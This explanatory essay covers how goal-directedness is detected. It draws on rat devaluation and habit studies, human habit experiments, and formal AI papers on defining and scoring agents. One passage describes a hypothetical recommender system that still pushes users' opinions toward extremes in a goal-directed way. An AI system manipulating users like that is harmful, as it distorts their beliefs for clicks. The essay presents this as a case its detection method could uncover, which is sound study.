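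Robert Rescorla soon found, to the contrary, that rats worked less for a food after a single illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether the difference in results depends on how close an action is to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose solution. Half the rats received the lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose.

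| | Ill immediately | Ill six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| First action, per minute in training | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Second action, per minute in training | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| First action in the test without sucrose | No significant difference between the groups | No significant difference between the groups |
| Second action in the test without sucrose | Significantly less often than the other group | Significantly more often than the other group |

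In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the food depend partly on a conditioned reaction to the food, which changes without a second taste. The first action is therefore better evidence that a rat is acting on the value it expects the outcome to have.

Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how often they pressed a lever for pellets unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry.

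### Longer training

Moderately trained rats press less for a devalued food, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing. An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows that these rats do dislike the food. The rats that became ill ate fewer pellets, but when no food was delivered, they pressed as often as rats that had not become ill. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others.

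Dickinson argued in 1985 that habit formation depends on whether a rat experiences how pressing more or less changes the amount of food it gets, not on the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat no longer experiences this because it presses and gets food at steady rates. Some reward schedules make this relation hard to detect from the start. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets three pellets, and one that presses 60 times gets six. If a pellet instead becomes available every ten seconds on average, both rats get between five and six. Rats form habits more readily on the second schedule.

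The effect of longer training does not always appear, even in rats. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 2002 study by Colwill and Triola as evidence against the effect.

### Five failures with people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training could create habits in people too. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

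de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by longer training. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, participants pressed 74% less when they saw the signal for that wrist and 2% less when they saw the signal for the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in this respect. An experiment with unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal also failed to show that longer training creates habits. So did one in which participants earned fictitious coins, some of which then lost their value.

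The remaining two experiments closely followed Tricomi's. The table shows how key presses per second changed between the end of training and the test.

| | New York, 1 day | New York, 3 days | Amsterdam, 1 day | Amsterdam, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average presses during training | 1,897 | 8,642 | 2,105 | 11,407 |
| Change for the snack they had eaten | −0.24 | −0.40 | −1.1 | −1.65 |
| Change for the other snack | +0.42 | +0.44 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
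| Difference between the two changes | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If longer training had created habits, the difference in the last row would have been smaller after three days than after one. It was not smaller in either city.

Tricomi's result may have had another cause. Her participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks. The one-day group took the test that day, but the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten the instruction. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day, though they suspect this difference between the studies is minor.

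People may still have habits despite these failures. Participants in the snack experiments still pressed quite often for food they no longer wanted. The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. People may also override a habit when they are paying attention. The test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak control over it, because both make a person keep pressing.

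Later researchers have had more success inducing habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, participants played a game on their phones in daily life, and longer training did create habits. The most engaged participants were more likely to keep acting for the outcome rather than out of habit, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, but the researchers excluded roughly half of the participants in one version and 30% in another. They have not yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits in everyday life.

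A field experiment by David Neal and colleagues shows how a habit can mislead an observer about what someone wants. When given stale popcorn in a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than those with a weak habit, even though they disliked it. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no difference to how much people ate.

### Agents as systems that adapt

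*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to formally define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

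Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the direction it chose with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right square with probability q and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With a p of 0.75 and a q of 0.9, this is 70%.

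| | p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the changes will turn right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. A clockwork mouse that always turns right gets cheese just as often in the original setting, but it doesn't adapt to the changes.

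Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables from the mechanisms that set them. The mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which take a new value on every trial. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese's usual location q. An experimenter who lifts the mouse into the left square once changes an ordinary variable but not the decision rule. Moving the cheese to the left on most trials changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns about it can change its rule.

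In a graph of the ordinary variables, arrows run from choice to position and from position to cheese. In the graph of mechanisms, arrows run from p and q to the mouse's decision rule. Both p and q stay the same from trial to trial, and the mouse can learn about them before it chooses, so these arrows don't mean that later events affect an earlier choice.

An experimenter who does not know which variables are decisions or goals can find out in three steps:

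1. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable or mechanism, and draw an arrow to any other that responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response continues when the variable whose mechanism changed no longer affects anything else. If it stops, that variable is only a means to something further.
3. Check whether the response stops when the possible decision no longer affects anything. If it does, the system was responding because of what its decision could achieve.

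If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead places the mouse in a random square, regardless of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the cheese's location. In this model, getting the cheese affects nothing else, so the arrow from q passes both checks. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the mouse's choice as the decision.

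Lucas objected to predicting the effects of policy from past data because people change their decision rules when the government changes its own. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change as their test for agency. Many methods for finding causes assume that each mechanism stays the same when others change. This assumption is reasonable for the relation between altitude and temperature, which is the same in every country, but it fails for an agent's decision rule.

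The procedure can also find goals that a system's designers did not intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from making users' views more extreme in order to get more clicks. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But if designers build that model from past users' data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model and therefore the system's recommendations. So the system could still influence users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

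### What the procedure takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct graph under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent makes the best decisions for its goals after every change. Without this assumption, the procedure again faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst action for its goal would adapt exactly like one that wanted cheese and always chose the best action.

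The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent, because it groups decisions by the goals they serve.

Kenton and colleagues' definition also covers behaviour that isn't guided by foresight. They allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials, and a rat with a habit can also adapt this way. The rats that kept pressing for a food they disliked pressed less once the lever delivered it again. They failed the devaluation test, which gave them no chance to relearn, but they would pass a test that let them do so.

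### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no definition with a score. The score shows how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a particular goal than by assuming that it is random. For a single decision with n options, it is

score = the average of [log P(choice) − log(1/n)]

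P is the probability a model gives to each choice. The model has a rationality parameter β, like the one in Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition, and the observer uses the β that best predicts the behaviour. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right.

| Mouse's behaviour | Average log probability under the best model | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
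| Moves at random | −0.69 | 0 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

The last two mice get the same score because the observer can predict both perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score when a system does worse than chance. They also show that the score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect.

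When the observer does not know the goal, the method scores many possible goals and keeps the highest score. This can make a goal look narrower than it is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach any of up to four squares on a grid while avoiding a cliff. As the number of acceptable squares grew, the agent's score for the true goal fell because it became easier to succeed by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest acceptable squares, so it appeared to be aiming only for those.

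A system can also score highly for a goal that merely fits the usual circumstances. If the cheese is always on the right, the clockwork mouse gets the full 0.69. Moving the cheese to the left exposes the difference, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate such goals from true ones. The choice of variables matters too. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score if its own actions can count as the "goal", so MacDermott and colleagues do not think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be informative.

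Researchers have also tried to infer what an agent believes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a procedure that mixes two sets of conditions in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse can choose between a familiar box and a new one, and the experimenter gradually raises the chance of cheese in the new box. If the mouse knows this chance and switches to the new box at 30%, it presumably expects to find cheese in the familiar box 30% of the time. The experimenter can infer this only if they already know that the mouse wants cheese and nothing else.

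*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead asks whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it cannot fully see. By this standard, even a machine with no outputs can count as taking "actions". Changing an outcome would reveal nothing about such a machine, because it has no behaviour that could change in response.

### Adaptation that happened earlier

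A system may fail to adapt to a changed outcome because its behaviour was fixed earlier, by design or training. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room gets cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because the finished program has a fixed decision rule but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

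Evolution can play the same role as a designer. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. This behaviour evolved because it usually led them to the sea, which is usually the brightest part of the horizon on a dark beach. Near street lamps, many crawl inland. An experimenter who moved the lights would find that the turtles do not adapt, and might wrongly conclude that their behaviour has nothing to do with reaching the sea. The adaptation took place over many generations, so no experiment on a single turtle can reveal it.

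### When a natural change can replace an experiment

Experimenters cannot test many human goals by changing the outcome. Nobody can make parents stop valuing their child's health to see whether they still take the child to the doctor. A person who saves for retirement may not see the result for forty years, and decisions such as choosing a career happen too rarely to repeat under different conditions. An observer could ask people what they would do if the outcome changed, but those with strong habits may not predict their own behaviour well.

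Sometimes circumstances change the outcome instead. Suppose 60 people cycle to each of two similar offices, and the owner of one makes its car park free. A year later, 35 people cycle to that office and 55 to the other. If cycling would otherwise have changed equally at both offices, about 20 people had been cycling to avoid the parking fee.

Such a change can replace an experiment if it meets three conditions. It should alter the outcome in question and little else. If the office also moved farther away, some people might have stopped cycling because of the distance. The change should also have a cause unrelated to the behaviour, as with the cigarette taxes, and the observer needs to know when people heard about it.

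The 35 people who still cycle are harder to interpret. They may want exercise, they may not know that parking is free, or they may cycle out of habit. The observer can rule out ignorance by telling them about the parking. If the office later moved to a building at a similar distance, also with free parking, that would help separate exercise from habit. People who cycle for exercise would still have a reason to cycle, while those who cycle out of habit would lose many familiar cues, as the people who ate popcorn in a meeting room did.
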